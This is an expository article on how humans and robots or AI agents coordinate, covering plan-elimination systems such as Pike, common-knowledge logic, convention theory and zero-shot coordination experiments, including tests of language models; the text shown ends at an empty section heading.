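In a second test, Levine and Williams measured speed on 500 randomly generated plans, allowing 30 minutes to compile each one. Pike ran out of time on 124 (24.8 percent). Only 94 of the plans had a feasible version, and Pike compiled 75 of these in time and carried them out. In 85.3 percent of these runs, the slowest decision took half a second or less, though a few runs had much longer delays. Levine and Williams expect real plans to be easier than random ones, and point out that a long preparation is usually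 acceptable in a factory if the robot then responds quickly.

They also advise people who write plans for Pike to include only the likelier contingencies, because every extra option adds to the work. If the human or the robot strays outside the written options, for example because the human does something the writer didn't think of, Pike detects the failure but cannot adapt. In the 2014 paper, Levine and Williams call this Pike's one major limitation.

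None of these tests had human subjects, but Levine and Williams also ran Pike on real robots in two demonstrations. One used the kitchen example, and in the other a person and several robots assembled part of an aircraft wing. A robot fetched a fastener if the person picked up the pliers, and the pliers if the person picked up a fastener. The demonstrations showed that Pike can run a physical robot at a comfortable pace. Levine and Williams left a user study to future work, so they have no data on how often people's choices match Pike's assumptions.

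### A robot that needs no orders

The closest evidence from people comes from Chaski, which works out who should do each job and when, whereas Pike works out which options remain. Chaski prepares the possible schedules in advance, chooses the robot's next job just before the robot starts it, and gives priority to schedules that keep the human from waiting.

Shah and colleagues had 16 people build three block structures with a mobile robot called Nexi. The parts for the upper levels were in bags on the floor. The human could fetch no more than one bag between structures, so the robot had to fetch at least three. Eight people worked with Chaski, which chose the robot's errands. The other eight directed the robot with spoken commands, such as "Nexi, bring me the Blue Squares." Everyone did the task twice.

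| Average | Chaski chose the errands | Human gave the orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human idle time, first trial | 5 s | 45 s |
| Human idle time, second trial | 8 s | 43 s |
| Time to finish, first trial | 13.6 min | 15.4 min |
| Time to finish, second trial | 11.2 min | 12.1 min |

Chaski cut idle time, the time a person spent watching the robot without handling any parts, by about 85 percent, and the reduction was statistically significant in both trials. Finishing times did not differ significantly. The reduction saved some 40 seconds of waiting in a task that takes 11 to 15 minutes, and with eight people per group whose times varied by several minutes, the experiment had little chance of detecting so small a difference.

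Participants also rated their agreement with 17 statements about the robot and the team. Those who worked with Chaski agreed more strongly that Nexi was trustworthy (p = .02), but no other rating differed significantly. With 17 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

In both groups, the human and the robot announced when they started and finished each activity, and Chaski relied on these announcements because it does not infer intent. The experiment therefore measures what a team gains when the human stops giving orders but still reports progress. That gain is still relevant to Pike because it suggests that a robot with a good plan needs much less direction.

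Shah and colleagues also made sure the human and the robot had the same plan. An experimenter read the rules to each participant, who had pictures of the structures and practised beforehand. Chaski's plan contained the same activities and ordering rules. Neither partner could abandon an activity after announcing it, because Chaski couldn't replan. The researchers had software to bypass the speech recognition if it failed, so that a misheard update wouldn't spoil a trial.

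### What elimination assumes about the human

Without such arrangements, a robot has to rely on assumptions about its partner. In the drink task, C1 alone establishes that only coffee can succeed once the robot has picked up the mug. It doesn't establish that the human will take the coffee. For elimination to work as a way of coordinating, four more things have to be true:

- The human is rational, in the sense of never knowingly making incompatible choices.
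- The human has the same feasible plans in mind as the robot.
- The human sees what the robot does.
- The human expects the robot to reason in the same way.

We can see what each premise contributes by dropping it and keeping the other three.

**Rationality.** Suppose the human knows C1 and has seen the mug, but takes juice out of habit. The robot can no longer be certain what the human will do next, or what an action reveals about intent. For example, Alice wants coffee one morning in ten, and on those mornings she always takes the mug. On the other mornings she wants juice, but one time in twenty she absent-mindedly takes the mug anyway. When the robot sees her take the mug, Pike would treat it as certain that she wants coffee, but the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent.

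Levine's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation*, extended the approach with probabilities of this kind. The robot then chooses actions that are safe enough and can ask a question when it is too unsure. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2021) criticise programs that assume people always choose what is best for them, or do so with some random error, because these models fit poorly when the outcome is uncertain. Pike assumes less about people than those programs do, since Alice only has to choose a breakfast that can work, not the best one.

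**The same feasible plans.** A human who thinks any cup will do may choose juice even when the mug is already on the counter, so the robot's prediction fails. The human's intent also becomes harder to infer. Alice may take the mug intending to have juice, and the robot will bring her coffee grounds. The robot can still adapt in the drink task when the human goes first, because it knows C1 and can fetch the container that fits the drink.

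This premise requires the human to work out what follows from the rules as well as know them. Pike derives every consequence of its constraints, which people don't do. Alice may know how long coffee and a bagel take and when she has to leave, but still reach for a bagel because she hasn't added up the times. Inferring coffee from a mug is therefore safer than inferring cereal from coffee. Zhang and Williams later used a simplified Pike, which assumes that everyone shares its beliefs, as the baseline for a robot that models its partner's beliefs.

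If the human's back is turned when the robot picks up the mug, the human still counts two feasible plans while the robot counts one. Taking the juice is then reasonable for the human. The robot again can't predict what the human will do, and it can't communicate its plan through an action the human doesn't see.

The robot also needs to see clearly what the human does. In the kitchen demonstration, Pike treated any movement of the mug that the robot hadn't caused as the human taking it. If someone slid the mug aside to reach the sugar, Pike would infer that they had chosen coffee.

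Whether the human expects the robot to reason the same way matters when the human has to act first. A human who wants juice can take it with confidence only if they expect the robot to respond with the glass. If they think the robot will bring a mug whatever happens, they may settle for coffee or wait to see what it does, and the robot can then no longer count on the human to show what they want. The expectation matters little once the mug is on the counter, because the human can see it and take the coffee without knowing how the robot reasons.

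If the robot has also been told to let the human choose, both may wait indefinitely, even though they know the same plans and can see each other. Pike avoids this by acting as soon as it finds a permitted action, but it may then pick the drink for the human. Waiting is better only if the robot has reason to believe the human expects it to adapt.

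## How much teammates must know about each other's knowledge

Whether the robot has such a reason depends on what it knows about the human's knowledge, including what the human knows about the robot. Write K_R p for "the robot knows p" and K_H p for "the human knows p", where p is any fact, for instance that C1 applies. Knowledge works like belief here, except that it can't be wrong. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, build levels of group knowledge from one operator, E, which stands for "everyone knows":

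E p = K_R p ∧ K_H p

E² p = E(E p)

C p = E p ∧ E² p ∧ E³ p ∧ …

E p holds when the robot and the human both know p. E² p adds that each knows the other knows it. C p, or common knowledge, holds when E p, E² p and every higher level hold. Each level implies those below it, but no finite level guarantees the next.

Nobody can hold an infinite list in mind, but Halpern and Moses also describe common knowledge in a single line, C p ≡ E(p ∧ C p). Common knowledge of p is a state in which everyone knows p and knows that they are in that state.

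Distributed knowledge is weaker than E p. A team has distributed knowledge of p when its members would know p if they pooled what they know. Suppose the robot knows that the only mug is in the dishwasher, and the human knows that the dishwasher will run for another hour. If they pooled this knowledge, they would know that they can't serve coffee for the next hour, but neither knows it alone.

Halpern and Moses had networks of computers in mind, and they point out that when processors share one memory and know only what it contains, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge. The two robots in the simulated spacecraft came close to this when they shared a knowledge base. A human and a robot have no such memory, so even a fact they both know may not be common knowledge.

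### Both know the rule, but the robot hesitates

Suppose the robot has C1 stored and the human has read the note on the fridge, but neither knows that the other knows the rule. Then both know C1 (E C1 holds), but the robot doesn't know that the human knows it (K_R K_H C1 doesn't hold). Suppose also that the robot puts the chance that the human knows C1 at 60 percent, and expects a human who doesn't know it to pick coffee or juice at random. If the robot fetches the mug, it estimates a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent risk of juice in the mug.

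The human does know C1, so the true risk is close to zero, but the robot can't rely on this when it plans because it doesn't know that the human knows C1. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as spoiling a drink, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 80 percent sure that the human knows the rule. If it can't ask, it does better to wait for the human to move first. But the human may have the same doubt about the robot, in which case both wait.

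If the robot had seen the human read the note, that one extra piece of knowledge would let it fetch the mug with confidence. For some other tasks, no finite number of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge is enough.

### Two generals who can't agree to attack

The standard example is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy and can communicate only by messenger. They win if they attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses.

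General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether the messenger got through, so he won't attack without a reply. B replies, but he doesn't know whether his reply got through, and he realises that A won't attack without it. A can confirm the reply, but then he doesn't know whether the confirmation got through. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

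The argument that they can never safely attack has three premises:

- A general attacks only if he is certain that the other will attack at the same time.
- If no message gets through, neither attacks.
- Any messenger may get lost, and the sender cannot tell.

Halpern and Moses prove the conclusion by induction, which we can put as follows:

1. Suppose that some number of delivered messages is enough for a safe attack, and let n be the smallest such number. It can't be zero, because without messages nobody attacks.
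2. Whoever sends message n can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way.
3. Since no general ever attacks alone, the other must attack too, even if message n gets lost.
4. So n − 1 messages were already enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

In *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, Halpern separates two claims that this proof combines. The first is that coordination of this kind needs common knowledge. If the generals' scheme never fails, a general who attacks can work out that both are attacking, so whenever they attack, both know it. Each can also work out that the other has reasoned the same way, and so on at every level. The second claim is that unreliable messages can't produce common knowledge. Someone who wants to avoid the proof's conclusion can challenge the first claim by relaxing what counts as coordination, or the second by finding a better channel than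 messengers.

The drink task has the same structure if the robot is in the pantry, the human is in the kitchen, and they have to commit at the same moment. Suppose they make coffee unless they agree otherwise, and the human proposes juice over a radio that sometimes drops messages. No number of confirmations would make switching to juice completely safe.

Better radios only partly help. Suppose every message arrives either instantly or after one second, but no message carries a timestamp. When the human sends a message, they have to wait a second to be sure that the robot has received it. The robot can't tell how long the message took, so it has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the human knows it has arrived. Halpern and Moses show that these delays keep adding up, so the two never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message includes the time of sending,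 its content becomes common knowledge one second after that time.

### The email game

Real generals would probably settle for less than certainty, as Halpern and Moses say. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) turned the problem into a game with payoffs, in which the players weigh risks instead of insisting on certainty. He showed that they may still fail to coordinate.

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of the game with a story from a psychology experiment. A butcher and a baker can make hot dogs together, which pays well only on days when the price is high. Either can instead work alone for a safe profit, the baker making dinner rolls and the butcher chicken wings. The baker's payoffs are below, and the butcher's are the same with the roles reversed.

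| Baker's choice | Butcher makes hot dogs | Butcher works alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot dogs, high price | 1.10 | 0 |
| Hot dogs, low price | 0.40 | 0 |
| Dinner rolls, any price | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Rubinstein's set-up, only one player learns which kind of day it is. Let that be the butcher. If the price is high, the butcher's computer emails the baker's, which automatically confirms, and the computers go on confirming each other's confirmations until an email gets lost. Each player sees how many emails their own computer has sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a 49 percent chance of the state that sets off the emails, and we can add that one email in a hundred goes missing. The reasoning then runs like this:

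1. If the price is low, the butcher works alone, since that pays more whatever the baker does.
2. A baker who gets no email thinks the price is almost certainly low. The alternative is that it was high and the first email got lost, which happens on only about one day in 200. The baker makes rolls.
3. A butcher who has sent one email and received no reply knows that either the email or the reply got lost. The email is slightly more likely to be the one, at 50.25 percent, and in that case the baker is making rolls. Hot dogs are therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 1.10, or about 0.55, and working alone pays 1.00.
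4. A baker who has sent one reply and heard nothing back faces the same odds about the butcher in step 3, and so makes rolls too. The argument repeats for any number of emails.

On average, the first email to get lost is the hundredth. By then, the two players have dozens of levels of knowledge that the price is high (each knows that the other knows, and so on), but rational players still work alone. If the high price had been common knowledge, both could reasonably have chosen to make hot dogs together.

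The result depends on the payoffs. Let a be the payoff for successful cooperation, b for trying it alone and c for playing safe. Cooperation is worth the risk only if the chance of company is at least

(c − b) / (a − b)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1 / 1.10, or about 91 percent. The induction holds whenever the threshold is at least 50 percent. If the penalty for acting alone were small, the butcher in step 3 could reasonably act despite the uncertainty.

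### Public events

Both examples rely on private messages, but people have other ways to inform each other. Halpern and Moses describe two ways people can come to have common knowledge, both taken from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. People can have it because they belong to the same community, just as the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers. They can also gain it by being present together when something happens.

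The muddy children puzzle shows how much hearing something together can add. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows this too. Their father announces to both of them that at least one is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice can tell from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, so she must be muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. When their father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each of them privately that at least one was muddy, they would have learned nothing.

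In the muddy children puzzle, two muddy children can work out that they are muddy only if everyone knows that everyone knows that at least one child is muddy. This is two levels of shared knowledge, written E², and k muddy children need k levels, or Eᵏ. A specific finite level is therefore exactly enough for some tasks, unlike the generals' coordinated attack, for which no finite level is enough.

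Strictly speaking, even the father cannot create common knowledge, because the children may take in his words at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses accept this but argue that a group can safely treat something as common knowledge if nothing its members will ever observe could contradict that assumption. In a kitchen, a difference of a few milliseconds between two listeners rarely matters.

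People seem to readily infer common knowledge from public events. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) told 60 people stories about two characters, Edward and Sally, and asked how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the two characters witnessed an event together, participants were on average 88 percent certain that Edward knew about it, 76 percent certain that he held a belief with two layers about who knows what, and 73 percent certain that he held one with six layers.

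In another study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers of "knows that", too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether such a belief was justified. When the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5 percent of participants said it was. When each guard had seen the spill but not the other guard, 17.5 percent said it was, though nothing in the cartoon supported the belief.

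Overestimating what a robot teammate knows can cause problems. Some people will assume that the robot shares an understanding it has had no chance to acquire.

### Believing it strongly enough

Public announcements can also fail, for instance if someone is wearing headphones. For such cases, Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed a graded version of common knowledge called common p-belief, where p is a probability. A claim is common p-belief when everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone thinks this, and so on.

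They also proved that it is enough to find an event with two properties, instead of checking the levels one at a time. Whenever the event happens, everyone must assign probability at least p to each of two things: that it has happened, and that the fact in question is true. For full common knowledge, p is 1.

Suppose a loudspeaker announces a high price, and the butcher and the baker each have an independent 95 percent chance of hearing it. Whenever both hear it, each is sure of the price and 95 percent sure that the other heard, so there is common 0.95-belief that the price is high, which is above the 91 percent threshold. If both make hot dogs whenever they hear the announcement, a baker who hears it can expect 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045, slightly more than the safe 1.00.

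The emails fail this test even though each is more reliable than the loudspeaker. The sender of the last email always thinks it slightly more likely than not that it got lost, so common belief in the high price never reaches 50 percent, however many emails arrive. For both partners to be able to use C1, a robot should therefore say it aloud in front of the human rather than send a string of messages.

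Krafft and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes the highest common p-belief an agent can perceive. It starts with all possible situations and removes those where somebody's belief is weakest, until none of the remaining situations fits what the agent has observed. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of situations, which is manageable for small tasks, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of details the robot tracks.

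### What people do

The butcher and baker scenario comes from *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014). The study included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined being the baker on a day when the price was high, and decided whether to try for hot dogs. They were told different things about what the butcher knew. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the approximate results.

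| What the baker knows | Share who chose hot dogs |
| --- | --- |
| The price | about 10% |
| The price, and that the butcher knows it | just under half |
| Also that the butcher knows the baker knows it | just under half |
| The price, from a public loudspeaker | about 90% |

The large jumps suggest that people treat private, shared and common knowledge as different situations. They paid much less attention to how many levels of shared knowledge they had. Krafft and colleagues also report that changing the payoffs made no difference.

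Nearly half of the people in the second row made what looks like a poor bet. The butcher in their story knows the price but doesn't know that the baker does, and the bakers in the first row were in roughly the same position. If only 10 percent of such butchers choose hot dogs, a baker who chooses them can expect about 0.11 instead of 1.00.

Krafft and colleagues compared these choices with four models. The best-fitting model assumes that people perceive a highest level of common p-belief and choose hot dogs with that probability. This explains why the two middle rows look alike, because common p-belief depends on the greatest doubt in the chain of beliefs, which is the same in both cases. The researchers call the results suggestive, and the evidence is thin because the models had only four averages to match and the researchers chose one parameter and one reading of the story partly for their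 fit.

They then used the answers already collected to simulate an artificial partner for the people in the experiment. A partner that always cooperated when it knew the price did well when the risk was low, while one that cooperated only when it knew that both of them knew the price did well when the risk was high. A partner that predicted people's choices with the common p-belief model did well in both cases, except when the risk was very high.

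Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested deeper levels of knowledge with a game that leaves them implicit in an everyday problem. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. Each wants to go to the canteen only if the other does, and anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for coffee. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both will be in before 9:00, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and so go to the office. Each ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge that there is time for coffee, but the same doubt remains at every earlier arrival time. The office is always the safe choice because the game heavily penalises going to different places.

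The 802 participants instead tried to meet even at the shallowest levels of shared knowledge, although the penalty for a mismatch was up to 921 times larger than the penalty for successful coordination. Most were online workers playing for a real bonus.

People in these experiments didn't wait for common knowledge, but the logicians' problem is still real, because players in the canteen game kept incurring penalties. A human partner will probably act on much less mutual knowledge than theory calls for, so a robot that waited for common knowledge would often leave that partner acting alone.

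### When one moves first

The robot and the human in the drink task can act in turn, and each sees what the other does. This removes most of the difficulty. Suppose the robot goes first. Once the mug is on the counter, the human only needs to see it and know C1 to choose coffee. The robot can fetch the mug with confidence if it knows C1, knows that the human knows it too, and knows that the human will see the mug and choose rationally, which are among the premises behind Pike. Of the levels of knowledge about C1, the pair therefore need just

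K_R C1 ∧ K_H C1 ∧ K_R K_H C1

This is weaker than E² C1, because the human doesn't need to know whether the robot knows the rule. Coffee is the right choice whether the robot picked the mug by reasoning or by luck.

If the human and the robot had to choose their actions at the same time, the robot's best choice would depend on what it expected the human to do, which would depend on what the human expected the robot to do, and so on. Taking turns ends this regress because whoever moves last responds to what the other has already done.

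Longer tasks need more levels of knowledge. Suppose the robot finishes the drink with milk or ice, and only milk goes with coffee. The human can choose coffee safely only if they know that the robot knows about the milk. The robot can count on the human to choose coffee only if it knows that the human knows this. Three moves that depend on each other can require three levels, but the number of levels is always finite.

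Letting the generals attack at different times would not help by itself. Halpern and Moses prove that with unreliable messengers, no scheme can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will too. The second general still has to find out about the first attack, whereas the human in the kitchen can see what the robot does.

When teammates see a mug together, its presence can become common knowledge, but seeing it doesn't give them common knowledge of the rule about what goes in it. A robot that assumes its visible actions explain its plan is confusing what teammates can see with what they know about the task.

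Some steps, such as lifting a heavy box, need both partners to act at the same time, but a small delay between them usually makes no difference. Halpern and Moses define a weaker form of common knowledge for such cases, called ε-common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know something within an interval ε instead of at the same instant. If the robot says "lift now" and both know that the human will hear it within half a second, they can lift within half a second of each other.

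### What it takes to be a team

Philosophers and computer scientists have also asked what people must mutually believe to count as acting together. For example, two drivers who happen to take the same road are not a convoy, even if one follows the other the whole way.

In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque base their answer on joint commitment. Teammates who are jointly committed to a goal mutually believe that they haven't yet reached it and that they all want to. If one of them privately discovers that they have reached the goal, that it has become impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds, that member may stop working towards it but must take on the goal of making the discovery mutually believed. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action together, so it carries the same duty.

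If the robot found neither coffee nor juice in the house, it would have to tell the human and not just give up silently. Engineers later used this duty to repair breakdowns in simulated helicopter teams.

The duty can be fulfilled even if messages may get lost, because it only requires teammates to try to establish mutual belief, which may be wrong. Halpern and Moses discuss a pair of computers in which the sender treats a message as common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and the receiver does so as soon as it receives it. They are mistaken only for the short time until the message arrives. A robot that calls out "no drinks left" and carries on as though the human had heard usually takes a similarly small risk.

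However, the joint commitment covers the goal, not every way of reaching it. Suppose the robot notices that the only glass is cracked. The team can no longer serve juice but can still make coffee. The goal of making a drink can still be achieved, so the robot has no duty to inform the human, who may then take the juice. The duty would apply here only if the two had already jointly committed to juice in a glass.

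SharedPlans, a theory that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), puts more weight on how the team will reach its goal. Teammates with a full shared plan mutually believe in a recipe, which is a set of actions and the constraints on them. They also mutually believe that somebody can do each part and intends to do it. They need not know how a teammate will carry out a part, so the human can rely on the robot to fetch a mug without knowing how its gripper works.

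Few teams start with a full plan, and Grosz and Kraus allow for partial ones. The robot and the human can begin with only the intention to make a drink and part of a recipe, as long as they are also committed to working out the rest. Each also intends the other to succeed, so the robot has a reason to mention the cracked glass even when they can still make the drink.

C1 belongs in the recipe because it links the robot's action to the human's. The pair can start without mutually believing C1, but they don't have a full shared plan until they do. If the robot fetches the mug before then, it commits them to a recipe the human may not know.

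## Teams whose members follow different conventions

Two teammates who mutually believe C1 still have two recipes to choose from, and C1 gives no reason to prefer either. People usually settle such choices by convention, but a new teammate may follow a different convention.

The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which defines a convention as a regular way of acting in a recurring coordination problem. Each person follows it because they expect the others to, and would have followed a different one if everybody else had. Drivers in Britain keep left and drivers in France keep right, and both systems work. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) explains that a convention also gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. If a household always has coffee before nine, its robot can treat the human's arrival at eight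 as a request for the mug.

Members of an ad hoc team must cooperate without having trained together or agreed on conventions, a problem that Peter Stone and colleagues put to AI researchers in 2010. A robot that joins an existing soccer team is in this position. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) distinguish ad hoc teamwork from a stricter problem, zero-shot coordination. An agent in an ad hoc team can usually learn how its partners behave as they play, whereas in zero-shot coordination it must rely on what it learned beforehand. It may, however, assume that its partners also prepared for strangers. Later researchers use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, and some of their agents adapt during the task.

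Two different misunderstandings can lead to juice in the mug. In the first, both partners know that only two plans work, but the robot expects coffee and the human expects juice. In the second, the human thinks that any cup will do. Seeing the mug on the counter is enough to correct the human in the first case, who knows C1, but not in the second. Conventions explain only the first misunderstanding, so we assume for now that both partners know C1.

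### Two good plans and no way to choose

Suppose again that the robot is in the pantry and the human is in the kitchen, and both must commit at the same moment, but now they have no radio. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the drink works and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Human takes coffee | Human takes juice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot fetches mug | 1 | 0 |
| Robot fetches glass | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the robot assigns to coffee. The mug is then worth q and the glass 1 − q, so the robot should fetch the mug whenever q is above one half. The human can reason about the robot in the same way.

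Suppose the robot last worked in a household where people chose coffee nine mornings in ten, so it fetches the mug and expects 0.9. The human's previous robot brought the glass nine mornings in ten, so the human takes juice and also expects 0.9. Their choices don't match, so they get 0, although both drew a sensible conclusion from good evidence and could have carried out either plan. Making C1 common knowledge wouldn't have prevented this, because both plans would still have been open.

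Two strangers are more likely to match when one convention dominates. If a share s of the population goes for coffee and the rest go for juice, two strangers drawn at random match with probability s² + (1 − s)². That is 50 percent if the population is evenly split and 82 percent if nine in ten go for coffee.

### Salience and team reasoning

People can sometimes break a tie by choosing whatever stands out. In Thomas Schelling's example, two friends who lose each other in New York have to guess where to meet, and a famous landmark is a better guess than a random street corner. Hu and colleagues point out that these focal points come from labels that mean something to both people because they share a background.

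A robot and a human may not share enough of a convention to coordinate their actions. Even a rule they both find obvious can fail. For example, if each picks the option that comes first alphabetically, the robot fetches the glass and the human takes the coffee, which C1 forbids.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested whether language models could break ties of this kind. In its Cat & Dog game, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to name it. They gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, but they haven't agreed what the light means, so if Bob guesses, their expected score is ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5.

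Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither code was inherently preferable, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. When the researchers had models write their strategies as programs, some programs matched cat with "on" by putting the words in order, while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched cat with "off". A program working from a German description could reverse the order of the animals, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

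Labels do help when they all suggest the same choice. In a game where the letters A and C stood for 1 and 2 in the natural order, independently written programs agreed almost every time. But in another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Without the arrow, the payoffs would have been enough to settle the choice.

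Newer models don't reliably avoid this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to remove the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did so more often when they reasoned for longer. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the original models choose the safe option consistently, but it also made them do worse in games where they could have developed a convention during play.

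Game theorists have proposed another approach, team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what I expect from you?" If coffee were worth 2 and juice 1, players who reasoned as a team would choose coffee. Players who reasoned individually might not, because a robot that expects the human to take juice should still fetch the glass. When the payoffs are equal, however, team reasoning doesn't break the tie.

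Team reasoning can still help the players avoid the tie. Hu and colleagues describe ten levers, each worth 1 point if two strangers both pull it. Strangers who pick at random match one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 points. Suppose one lever is worth only 0.9. Players who guess among the other nine average 1/9, or about 0.11 points, while players who both see that the 0.9 lever is the only distinctive one score 0.9 by pulling it.

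In the drink task, choosing at random earns 0.5, so the pair should prefer any third drink worth more than 0.5 that both can identify as the odd one out. Taking turns also breaks the tie where the task allows it, but it helps less when the partners disagree about what an action means.

### One team, two legends

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) studies an experiment that deliberately created such a disagreement in human teams. Three players had 15 minutes to search a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft and treat as many victims as possible. They could talk by voice chat and leave numbered blocks near doorways to mark what was inside. Before the mission, each player received a legend for the numbers.

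| Marker | Legend given to two players | Legend given to the third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no victim | regular victim |
| 2 | regular victim | no victim |
| 3 | critical victim | critical victim |

Nobody told the players that their legends might differ. Either legend would work if all three players used it, but the player whose legend differs misunderstands the others' marks. When a teammate marks an empty room with a 1, that player expects to find a victim inside.

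Soares and colleagues built a program called ToMCAT to work out which player had a different legend from the rest of the team. It tracked when a victim appeared on a player's screen and which marker that player placed next. A player who sees a victim and places a 2 is probably following the majority legend, but might have adopted that legend from teammates. ToMCAT therefore also estimated which legend the team as a whole was using. The researchers assumed that players notice every victim on their screen and remember it for about five seconds.

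On 52 missions, ToMCAT picked the right player 65 percent of the time, with a spread of 17 points between different splits of the data. Random guessing would get 33 percent. Soares and colleagues also compared ToMCAT with human observers on another 12 missions. ToMCAT got five right (41 percent) and the observers got four (33 percent), but random guessing would get at least five right more than a third of the time. The scoring also counted a mission as wrong when the observers' votes were tied, so the comparison doesn't establish that ToMCAT is better than people at picking the right player.

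ToMCAT was given both legends and the fact that exactly one player had the other legend, information that a robot would usually lack. Its mistakes came mostly from missions where players hardly used the markers or invented their own meanings, such as using a 2 to mark a room with rubble to clear. It also didn't use what the players said to each other. Every team had a mismatched legend, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points teams lost because of the mismatch.

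### How agents acquire private conventions

Artificial agents can end up with different conventions without anyone planting them. Developers often train a pair of agents by self-play, where the agents practise together many times and each does more of whatever has earned points. In the drink task, let p be the probability that the robot fetches the mug and q the probability that its training partner takes coffee. Their expected score is

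pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

As p rises, the score changes at a rate of 2q − 1. If q happens to start slightly above one half, the robot scores higher by fetching the mug more often. Coffee then scores higher for the partner too, who chooses it more often, until the two always make coffee. If q starts slightly below one half, the same process leads them to always make juice. Two pairs trained by the same program can therefore acquire opposite habits, and although each pair gets full marks, both would get zero if they swapped partners.

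Larger tasks allow many more private codes. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice signals a number from 1 to 4 with one of four actions. Bob gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and can opt out for 0. There are 24 ways to assign each number its own action. Two codes chosen at random agree on one number on average, so if Bob applies the wrong partner's code, he can expect 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round and would do better to opt out.

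In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired people with AI agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. Some agents had trained only with themselves (self-play) or with other agents, and others had trained with a program that imitated recorded human play. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitation program scored significantly higher overall, with a clear lead in three kitchens and about the same score as the best alternative in the other two.

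In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data tended to move in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. They kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues report this as an informal observation. Conventions may not explain the whole gap in scores, since people also move more slowly than an ideal partner. The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

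Hu and colleagues tried to remove private conventions during training. Their method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the parts of a task that are interchangeable. Swapping mug with glass and coffee with juice leaves the drink task unchanged, so in half of the training rounds the partner's habits are reversed. The average score becomes

½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = ½

whatever p and q are. A habit of making coffee no longer earns anything extra, so the agent looks for a plan that survives the relabelling. Among the ten levers, that is the one worth 0.9, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment separately trained Other-Play agents all found it.

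Other-Play needs someone to list the interchangeable parts beforehand, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that these depend on each kitchen's layout. Even with that list, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that Other-Play can leave several solutions that don't work together. Agents then need a tie-breaking rule, which their designers would have to agree on.

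### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

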